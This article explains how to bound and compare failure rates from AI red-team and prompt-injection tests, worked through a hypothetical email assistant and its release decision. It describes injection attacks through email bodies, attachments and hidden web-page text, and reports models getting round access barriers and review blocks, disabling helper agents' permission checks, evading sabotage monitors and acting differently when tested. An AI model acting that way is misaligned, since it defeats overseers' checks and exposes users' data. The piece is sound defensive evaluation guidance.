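Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 520 different attacks and none succeeds. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. An assistant that follows one attack in 1,000 would resist all 520 about 59% of the time.

### The rule of three

If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound *U* is the success rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

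$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *U* the logarithm of 1 − *U* is about −*U*. So *nU* is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

$$U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, as long as *n* is above 30.

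| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.10017% |

A clean result on 520 attacks therefore puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the attack success rate. Out of 10,000 similar attacks, up to about 57 might succeed. It takes 299 clean trials to bring the bound below 1% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. One successful attack raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so one success in 520 attacks gives a bound of about 0.9%.

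The 95% means that if testers ran many audits of the same size, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for false alarms in detecting AI-written text. It notes that the bound does not give the probability that a particular system's rate is low, and that the formula requires a fixed number of trials. A team that uses the results to decide when to stop needs a different method.

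Other methods give slightly different limits. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), two fixed attacks never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 144 AgentDojo cases, and the paper reports an upper limit of 2.6% on their success rate. This is higher than the 2.1% given by the rule of three, mainly because the paper uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

The bound covers only failures that the judge recorded, so if the judge misses half of all failures, the bound for 520 clean trials doubles to about 1.15%. It also covers only the population the tester sampled from. Sending one prompt 520 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs wider margins of error because the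 tester might have drawn different questions.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

A bound leaves open how much a clean result should reassure a team that already had some view of the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July paper from the security company APIsec's research lab, answers this with a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable a clean result would be if the system failed at some rate *p* with how probable it would be at a safer rate, here half of *p*:

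$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and a ratio of 0.1 shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower one. For 520 clean prompts and a *p* of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so a tester who started at even odds would now give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. For a *p* of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%.

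The number of clean prompts needed grows in proportion as failures become rarer.

| Higher failure rate (*p*) | To shift the odds 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur says the size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the system is safe start even, the team needs a hundredfold shift in those odds.

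The table also implies that if a team can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds once *p* is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. For the email assistant, that evidence could be a software rule that blocks outside attachments, since the rule works however rarely the model fails.

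*Refusal Is Not Robustness* proposes another way to study rare failures, which is to add up the probabilities of harmful replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to compute a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm. This minimum can be above zero even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful replies. It can prove that a danger exists but not that a system is safe.

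Kaur thinks benchmarks have some value. If the two candidate failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds at least tenfold toward the lower rate. Even one failure would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate predicts about five. If the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

These results assume that the trials are approximately independent and share one failure rate. The ceiling of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about budgets. Comparing *p* with zero instead of half of *p* would only halve the number of prompts. The failure rates are also assumed. Kaur uses 1% for leading models and says that published estimates are sparse. A rate of 1% is high for prompt injection against the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which failed in about 0.1% of single attempts on known attacks. Teams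 testing such models should plan for the second row of the table or lower.

### Attacks that work on everything

An attack can have a high success rate and still be a poor test. Suppose a tester counts an email assistant as hijacked if a planted line makes it include a certain word in its summary. Nearly every assistant might do so, including ones that would never forward a file, so the result would do little to help the tester identify which assistants are dangerous.

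Kaur expresses this with two rates. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a test produces a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it does so in an acceptably safe one. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>). The rates below are hypothetical.

| Success against an unsafe system | Success against an acceptable system | Ratio after one clean result | Ratio after five |
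|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

All three attacks have the same success rate against unsafe systems. One clean result from the first attack provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark that has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. Clean results from the third attack would provide no evidence of safety, however many there were.

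To estimate *q*<sub>1</sub>, a tester needs a system known to be vulnerable, such as a copy of the email assistant with its injection defences removed. If the attack also fails against that copy, its failure against the real assistant is no reassurance. Kaur says laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against these models. The other rate, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is harder to estimate because it requires a system the tester already has reason to call safe.

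### Rewordings of one prompt

Twenty-five rewordings of one request are not 25 independent trials, because a model that answers one is more likely to answer another. In Heverin's study, for example, all of GPT-4o's escapes came from 18 of the 65 base prompts.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if every result in a group is the same. With groups of *m* runs, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

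$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

GPT-4o had 1,625 runs in groups of 25. If ρ, the correlation between runs in the same group, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, and the runs provide about as much information as 480 independent runs (1,625/3.4). If ρ were 1, they would provide only as much as 65.

A ρ of 0.1 is realistic for this kind of test. Even if GPT-4o's 71 escapes were spread as evenly as possible over the 18 prompts, ρ would be about 0.085, and any less even spread would make it higher. Measured values in other studies are larger:

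- *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, found a ρ of 0.171. Its 8,830 responses carried the information of about 1,716, so its published margins of error were about 2.3 times too narrow.
- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention, found a ρ of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were worth about 407.

Correcting for clustering does not always change the conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts built from 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging related prompts together before testing reduced the main effect only from 0.82 to 0.80, which was still far too large to be explained by chance.

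For a clean result, Kaur warns against putting the effective number of runs into the exact formula, because the design effect corrects a variance rather than a count of trials. A better method uses the Beta model of how prompts differ, with a value of ρ from earlier tests. The table applies each approach to an invented clean result with 65 base prompts, 25 rewordings of each, and no escapes.

| Treatment of the 1,625 clean runs | Upper bound on the escape rate |
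|---|---|
| All runs independent | 0.18% |
| Beta model with ρ of 0.1 | 0.37% |
| Exact formula with 478 runs | 0.62% |
| Only the 65 base prompts counted | 4.5% |

The tester can't estimate ρ from the clean runs because their results don't vary. Resampling doesn't help either. *Cortex* (2026) notes that when every group has the same result, resampling gives an interval of zero width, which is not evidence that the uncertainty is zero.

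Failures and trials in a report also need to be in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. These counts give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw such a response, but the card doesn't include the number of such responses among the 1,640 sampled.

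### One campaign is one trial

An adaptive attacker bases each prompt on the results of earlier ones. An expert who sends 100 prompts, revising each after reading the last reply, has therefore run one trial with a budget of 100 prompts. Kaur and *Cortex* both count trials this way. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no information carried over.

Counting each prompt as a trial makes a clean result look far stronger than it is. If 20 experts each spend a day attacking the email assistant and all fail, they might send 2,000 prompts in total. Using 2,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the chance that a prompt succeeds. The correct calculation counts each expert as a trial, which gives an upper bound of about 14% on the chance that a similar expert would succeed in a day.

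The 14% refers to a much more demanding test than a single fixed prompt, so a few campaigns can still be useful. If each campaign had a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one, two independent failures would multiply the odds that the system is acceptable by 81.

### Comparing two versions

Before an update, a team usually wants to know whether the new version is safer than the old one. Answering that takes much more data than bounding one version's failure rate. With 520 prompts, a version that fails 1% of the time will have about five failures and one that fails 0.5% of the time will have two or three, a difference that chance can easily produce or hide.

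The usual way to plan such a test is to choose its power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For two separate sets of independent prompts, the number needed for each version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two failure rates. The value *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842 for 80% power. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%,

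$$n=\frac{6.18\times(0.0099+0.004975)}{0.005^2}\approx 3{,}679$$

Kaur gives the same figure, and 4,670 for a test that looks for a change in either direction. Only 299 clean prompts are needed to bound a single version's rate below 1%. With 520 prompts per version, the team would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. Detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, which is closer to the rates of the strongest current models, would take about 18,500 prompts per version according to the formula.

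Sending both versions the same prompts can reduce these numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows by how much:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}-\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

The values *x<sub>A</sub>* and *x<sub>B</sub>* are the two versions' expected scores on the same prompt. Their covariance is high when both versions tend to fail on the same prompts, and pairing then removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others.

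To compare two versions of a system on pass-or-fail results, a tester can use McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts that one version passes and the other fails. If the versions are equally safe, each of these prompts is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 2,000 prompts and the new one on 10.

| Analysis | Only the old version failed | Only the new version failed | Two-sided *p*-value |
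|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Not used | Not used | 0.07 |
| Paired, all the new version's failures shared with the old | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Paired, no failures shared | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

The totals are the same in all three rows, but only the second row gives strong evidence of an improvement. In that best case, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes roughly 1,230 prompts instead of 3,679.

Pairing cannot remove the randomness in each reply, so Miller also recommends running each prompt several times. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, collecting 10 answers per question instead of 1 cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

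When both versions receive every prompt, much of the similarity within a group of rewordings cancels out of the comparison. The ordinary design effect would then make the margins of error too wide, so *Who Gets Named* compares models within each prompt. Miller gives a formula that uses the paired differences and accounts for any similarity that remains within groups.

### What more prompts cannot fix

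All these calculations assume that the test attacks resemble the attacks the system will face. If every test attack arrives in the body of an email, 520 clean results put no limit on the success rate of attacks through attachments, and running more tests of the same kind would not change that.

Kaur compared two jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. But ordinary queries are mostly not attacks, so a good set of attacks should differ from them. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic to use instead.

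*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) partly fills that gap for web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. A tester who only pastes attacks into visible text would miss how most of these injections reach a model.

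A test that copied these injections would also be incomplete. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would probably have missed a changed account number in an ordinary-looking invoice. In their trials on 13 models, the injections they collected worked at most 8% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defence succeed far more often than fixed ones, so a skilled attacker would have little reason to use the collected injections.

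A model may also have learned to resist particular attacks that were published before its training, so a clean result on those attacks may not show that it would resist new ones. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product by its own developer, says that well-known public injection datasets almost certainly appear in the training data of any modern detector built on a language model. Adding more prompts from the same datasets would not solve this problem.

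New or secret tests are the main remedy. For *SoK* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues wrote new harmful requests that overlapped little with HarmBench and tried 13 jailbreak methods on them. The average success rate was about 48% against four models released before HarmBench and 43% against five released after it, so the newer group was only slightly more resistant to unfamiliar requests. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST had started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see.

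A model may also behave more safely when it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), an explicit cue that a prompt was part of a safety test made all four models refuse more harmful requests in all six languages.

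## Using the results before and after release

Before testing a new version of the email assistant, a team should decide which results would stop its release. Kaur recommends registering the harms, the target rates and the decision rule in advance, because a team that has seen its results can redefine success to fit them. The limits in this worked example are illustrative, and another company could reasonably choose very different ones.

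### Attackers and tolerated harm

The team starts by listing who might attack and what they would want. A stranger who can email any employee might try to get private files, send messages in the employee's name or change a fact in a summary. An employee might ask the assistant to write a threatening letter.

Each goal then needs a limit on its success rate. One way to set the limit is to work back from the loss that the company would tolerate:

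$$\text{limit} = \frac{\text{tolerated loss per year}}{\text{attempts per year} \times \text{cost of one success}}$$

Suppose a company expects ten serious attempts a year to steal files, a theft would cost $500,000, and the company accepts an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The limit on the attack success rate is then 1%. For a low-harm goal, such as adding an advertisement to a summary, the limit could be 10%.

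All three inputs are guesses. The number of attempts is especially uncertain, since one message sent to a thousand inboxes counts as a thousand attempts. Cost estimates also vary widely. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. At that cost, the limit would fall to about 0.085%, and the number of clean trials needed to support it would rise from 299 to about 3,500.

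### The configuration under test

Before testing, the team records and freezes everything that could change the result: the model version, system prompt, temperature, tools, filters, permissions, confirmation rules and judge. For example, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer service, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. Set-up mistakes can also distort scores. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on a health benchmark 19 days after release because the tests were misconfigured.

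The team should base the release decision on test results for the complete system that people will use. The team should also run the tests with the filters off to learn how much of the protection depends on the filters.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a case in which this second test found a weakness. SecureBio tested several versions of the system with the same underlying model and different safeguards. With the separate biology filters off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start, so tests of the complete system would have given a perfect score before and after the fix, without showing that the filters had been providing nearly all of the protection.

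### Four sets of tests

The team builds four sets of tests, because no single set can catch old failures, find new ones and estimate a failure rate.

- **Known failures** are attacks that worked on an earlier version or in production. They show whether an old weakness has returned.
- **Reworded neighbourhoods** are variants of requests that the assistant refused and of injections that it ignored. They show where a small change of wording gets through.
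- **Held-out cases** are attacks that the people building the assistant never see. They provide the estimate of the failure rate.
- **Adaptive campaigns** give a person or program a fixed budget to attack the new version and revise each attempt.

OpenAI used a similar mixture for GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests. It reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. Holding out a whole attacker is a stricter check than holding out some of its prompts, because prompts from the same attacker may share techniques that the model has learned to resist.

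The number of runs per case depends on the set. A known failure may recur only occasionally, so one clean run does not show that the team has fixed it. If an attack still succeeds 10% of the time, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The reworded cases and the original wording also need several runs each, so that the team can tell whether a different result comes from the wording or from chance. For the held-out set, a fixed number of runs is better used on new attacks than on repeats. The team can then rerun any that succeed to see how reliably they work.

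For each run, a judge labels the reply and a program checks the assistant's actions, including attempted tool calls that failed.

### How many held-out attacks

To put the 95% upper bound below 1%, the team needs 299 clean independent trials. If it writes ten rewordings of each attack and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so it needs roughly 570 runs, or 57 attacks. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 1,100 runs. The design effect is only a planning approximation. If all 570 runs are clean and the correlation is 0.1, the Beta model from the previous section gives an upper bound of about 0.75%, which leaves some margin.

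A test that allows no failures will often reject a good system. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. A test of 473 independent runs can allow one failure and still keep the upper bound below 1%, and the same assistant would pass it about 92% of the time.

The team needs to choose the larger test before testing starts. If it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one failure, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

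### One failing stratum

In this invented release test, the team runs 300 separately written attacks or requests in each of six strata.

| Stratum | Limit | Failures in 300 runs | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data sent out after an injection in an email body | 1% | 0 | 0.99% | Pass |
| Private data sent out after an injection in an attachment | 1% | 4 | 3.0% | **Fail** |
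| Message sent in the worker's name | 2% | 1 | 1.6% | Pass |
| Date or figure changed in a summary | 5% | 3 | 2.6% | Pass |
| Advertisement added to a summary | 10% | 5 | 3.5% | Pass |
| Threatening letter written for the user | 5% | 2 | 2.1% | Pass |

The assistant failed in 15 of 1,800 runs, or 0.83%. Four attacks in attachments got private files out, and the upper bound on that stratum's failure rate is three times its limit. A team that required only an average failure rate below 1% would still have released the assistant.

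Every stratum has to pass, so adding strata does not make a bad release more likely to get through. If one stratum really is at or above its limit, the release still has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, adding strata gives good releases more chances to fail by bad luck.

The team also gives five testers a day each to attack the assistant. Even if all five failed, the upper bound on a similar tester's chance of success would be about 45%, so the campaigns can't support a limit as low as 1%. The team can instead agree beforehand to hold the release after any successful theft of files until someone has investigated it. In the example, two testers succeed, both through attachments, which supports the result in the table.

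Finally, the team checks that the assistant still does its job. The team might require it to complete at least 95% of a set of legitimate tasks, including some in which the user wants it to follow instructions in an email. This check is needed because an assistant that ignored every attachment would pass the attack tests.

### Choices after a failure

The team could narrow the assistant's permissions, for example by having the software block all outgoing files once the assistant has opened an attachment from outside the company. This can work quickly and does not depend on how the model interprets the attachment. The team would still need to test other routes by which data could leave, because a model may try to get round a barrier. When OpenAI put barriers such as access errors in simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The tests were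 mostly low-stakes and involved no attacker, but an injection could encourage the same behaviour.

A confirmation step would let the worker approve each outgoing file. If the company wants to avoid interrupting people, a second model can review the action instead. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review that does this. In tests where Auto-review had just blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither. The reviewer is part of the system under test, so the team needs to target it in the attacks too.

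A third choice is to fix the weakness by retraining the model or adding a filter that scans attachments, then test again. The four successful attacks now count as known failures, so the team needs fresh held-out attacks to measure the new rate. It also has to retest the other strata, since the fix may have changed the results there. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra gives an idea of the time involved. SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, 2026, reported preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

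The team can also delay the release, or release the assistant without the ability to open attachments. Releasing it without attachments keeps most of the benefit if workers mainly want help with ordinary messages. If the old version is still running, the team should test it on the same attacks before choosing a delay, because it may be more vulnerable than the new one.

### Pass marks and diagnostic measures

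An automatic release check needs measures that improve only when the system gets safer or more useful. Some measures that work well for finding weaknesses do not meet this requirement.

| Measure | Suitable as an automatic pass mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on harmful outcomes in each stratum | Yes | It relates directly to the harm that the team wants to limit |
| Number of known failures that return | Yes | Each one is a specific weakness that the team meant to fix |
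| Share of legitimate tasks completed | Yes, as a minimum | It catches systems that look safe because they do too little |
| ASR@*k* on fixed attacks | Yes, with the same attacks and the same *k* | A change in either one changes the figure |
| Results of adaptive campaigns | No, but a serious success should stop the release for review | The difficulty depends on the attacker |
| Share of base prompts with an escape | No | It rises with the number of rewordings |
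| Refusal Boundary Entropy (RBE) | No | It treats safe and harmful outcomes alike |

Suppose the assistant fully complies with 24 of 25 rewordings of a harmful request and, after a fix, complies with about half of them. The assistant has become safer, but its RBE for that request rises from 0.24 bits to about 1 bit. A release check that set a maximum RBE could accept the old version and reject the fixed one.

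High entropy is still a useful reason to look more closely at a request. The team can sort its base prompts by entropy or number of escapes, read the replies and look for a common cause, such as a type of document or a role given to the model. Heverin recommends this kind of testing around known refusals, with separate results for each type of output and for partial compliance, but he does not claim his figures provide general thresholds.

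### When to test again

A result applies to the configuration that produced it. The size of the retest should depend on what has changed.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All four sets, with new adaptive campaigns |
| New system prompt | Held-out attacks, rewordings and legitimate tasks in every stratum |
| New tool or wider permission | Every harmful goal that the tool makes possible, through each channel the assistant reads |
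| New or changed filter | Attacks with the filter on and off, and legitimate emails that the filter might block |
| New source of text, such as shared calendars | New strata for that source |
| Successful attack or newly published technique | Known failures, plus a campaign based on the technique |

A newer model can be weaker in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's disclosure that both models had regressed in jailbreak resistance, after which OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A company replacing GPT-6 Astra with either model would therefore need new test results.

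Companies that rent a model from a supplier should ask for a fixed version where possible, because otherwise the supplier can change the model without any action on their part. Testing a small set of known attacks every day can reveal a large change, although it will miss a small one. If a type of attack that usually fails starts succeeding in 10% of runs, 29 runs a day would show at least one success on 95% of days.

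### Monitoring and incidents

Monitoring can find behaviour that is too rare to appear in a release test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, started helper agents with their permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model did this to finish the user's task and showed no sign of a separate goal. A test with 300 independent runs would miss behaviour that rare at least 97% of the time.

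For the email assistant, useful records include which documents the model read, which tools it tried to call, which calls the software blocked and which confirmations workers declined. In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises teams to watch for failed tool calls, because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an injection. These records contain private mail, so the company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

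The monitor has to be accurate enough for staff to keep up with its alerts. Suppose the company receives 10,000 emails a day, two of which contain injections. If the monitor flags 90% of injections and 0.1% of ordinary emails, staff will see about twelve alerts a day, about two of them real. With a false-positive rate of 1%, they would see about 100 false alerts a day and might stop reading them.

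A monitor that depends on the model's written reasoning may also become less reliable as models change. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. Records of actions provide separate evidence, since sending a file outside the company leaves a trace regardless of what the model wrote.

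When an attack succeeds, the team can put it back into the tests in four steps:

1. Save the complete input and configuration, then rerun the case to estimate how often the attack works.
2. Limit the damage straight away, for example by turning off the tool that the attacker used.
3. Add the attack to the known failures, and use rewordings of it to find how far the weakness extends.
4. Ask people who are not working on the fix to write new attacks with the same technique for the held-out set.

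The original attack shouldn't go into the held-out set, because the developers will use it to build the fix.

A team can also use production records to test a new version on realistic work before release. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. On matched tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most ordinary traffic contains no attack, so this method is better for finding accidents and unnecessary caution than for measuring resistance to injection.

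A monitor that raises few or no alerts does not establish a low attack success rate, because the team doesn't know how many attacks arrived, how many the assistant ignored or how many succeeded unnoticed. Checking a random sample of sessions without alerts can reveal some of the attacks the monitor missed, but finding none in the sample does not rule them out in the other sessions.

### Tuning to a fixed test

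A test set becomes less informative each time developers use its results to choose or improve a system. They may train on the attacks or add a filter that recognises the attacks' wording. Even if they do neither, they can select a version that scored well by chance.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on the same 300 attacks. Each version has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures. If the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one version showed none. But the versions would share many weaknesses, which would reduce this figure. The team would still be wrong to report the best version's result as if it had tested only that version.

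Developers can use the known failures and reworded cases as often as they like, because those sets exist to guide their work. They should keep the held-out set sealed until they have chosen a candidate, use it once for the decision, and then move its cases into the development sets. Kaur suggests that independent bodies maintain held-out tests under controlled access.

Public tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish them. Scores on a replacement test can't be compared with scores on the old one, so the team needs to run the old version of its system on the new test too. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra when it changed some of its alignment tests, and published the new results.

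### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish enough detail for a customer to see some of the differences between attacks, although their reports cover different things.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Average over single queries in its own injection tests; 1, 10 and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark; up to 200 in adaptive tests |
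| Adaptive attackers | Jailbreaks over several turns, with results by number of attempts | Injections against coding, browser and other agents, plus a live bug bounty |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks without production safeguards; Gray Swan's attacks with safeguards on | Several injection tests with and without safeguards |
| Breakdown | Direct and indirect injection; jailbreaks by type of harm | Type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards |

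Results with and without safeguards are especially useful because comparing them shows how much the safeguards contribute. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards helped, but attackers still succeeded in more than half of cases.

Adaptive attacks have succeeded far less often in coding environments. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, reports an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% for the new generation, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. That test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Neither figure shows how an email agent would perform, because results for Opus 4.6 varied widely by type of agent.

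Anthropic also reports on a bug bounty in which outside researchers look for working attacks on its agents. These researchers can find attacks that an automated tester would miss, though the bounty's success rate, like the 2026 competition's, depends on who takes part.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. On OpenAI's set of 1,810 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the gap between 8.5% and 9.2% does not justify choosing one model over the other, because the attacks and the agents around the models may differ.

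Published reports often leave out the figures needed to judge their precision. In July 2026, before the autumn reports, Kaur published a review of nine public documents from leading developers. The review found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how similar related trials were to one another.

### Official guidance

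Government agencies and security organisations give more advice on controls and methods than on acceptable failure rates. CAISI says security tests need to keep changing because attackers keep adapting to particular systems, and it recommends public competitions as one source of new attacks. In the 2026 competition, participants hijacked every model at least once, and the more capable models were not consistently more secure. A company choosing a model for an agent therefore can't judge its security by its general ability.

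NIST, which includes CAISI, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support standards for secure agents that can work with one another. The National Cyber Security Centre post recommends monitoring an agent and limiting what it can do after it has read untrusted text.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language model applications. It recommends giving the application only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions and regularly attacking the system in tests. It advises testers to treat the model as an untrusted user, which means checking whether the surrounding software still prevents harm when the model does what the attacker wants.

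Neither the OWASP list nor the National Cyber Security Centre post gives a pass mark. A company that follows both still has to set its own limits for each kind of harm.

### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a clean result, to be completed separately for each type of harm. The table shows the core fields completed for the first stratum in the worked example. The last three results are additional invented figures.

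| Field | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Private data sent outside the company; a stranger who can email a worker |
| Test method | Fixed held-out attacks in email bodies |
| Trial unit | One separately written attack |
| Number of trials | 300 |
| Number of failures | 0 |
| Runs per attack | 1 |
| Correlation within groups | Assumed to be zero, because no attack is a rewording of another |
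| Upper bound | 0.99%, with 95% confidence |
| Bound adjusted for related trials | 0.99%, under the same assumption |
| Success against a copy without injection defences | 114 of 300 |
| Success of attack types that developers had not seen | 0 of 60 |
| Effect of rewording | No failures in 200 further runs |
| Coverage | English emails only; no attachments, calendars or shared files |
| Claim supported | Similar attacks succeed less than 1% of the time against this configuration |

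The result for the copy without defences shows that the attacks can work. The coverage entry shows that the 0.99% bound does not cover attachments, where the assistant failed.

The full template also has fields for the smallest difference between versions that the test could reliably detect and the strength of evidence the team required before release. For harms too rare to test this way, Kaur wants developers to name the other evidence they rely on, such as a test showing that the software blocks every outgoing file even when the tester writes the model's tool calls by hand.
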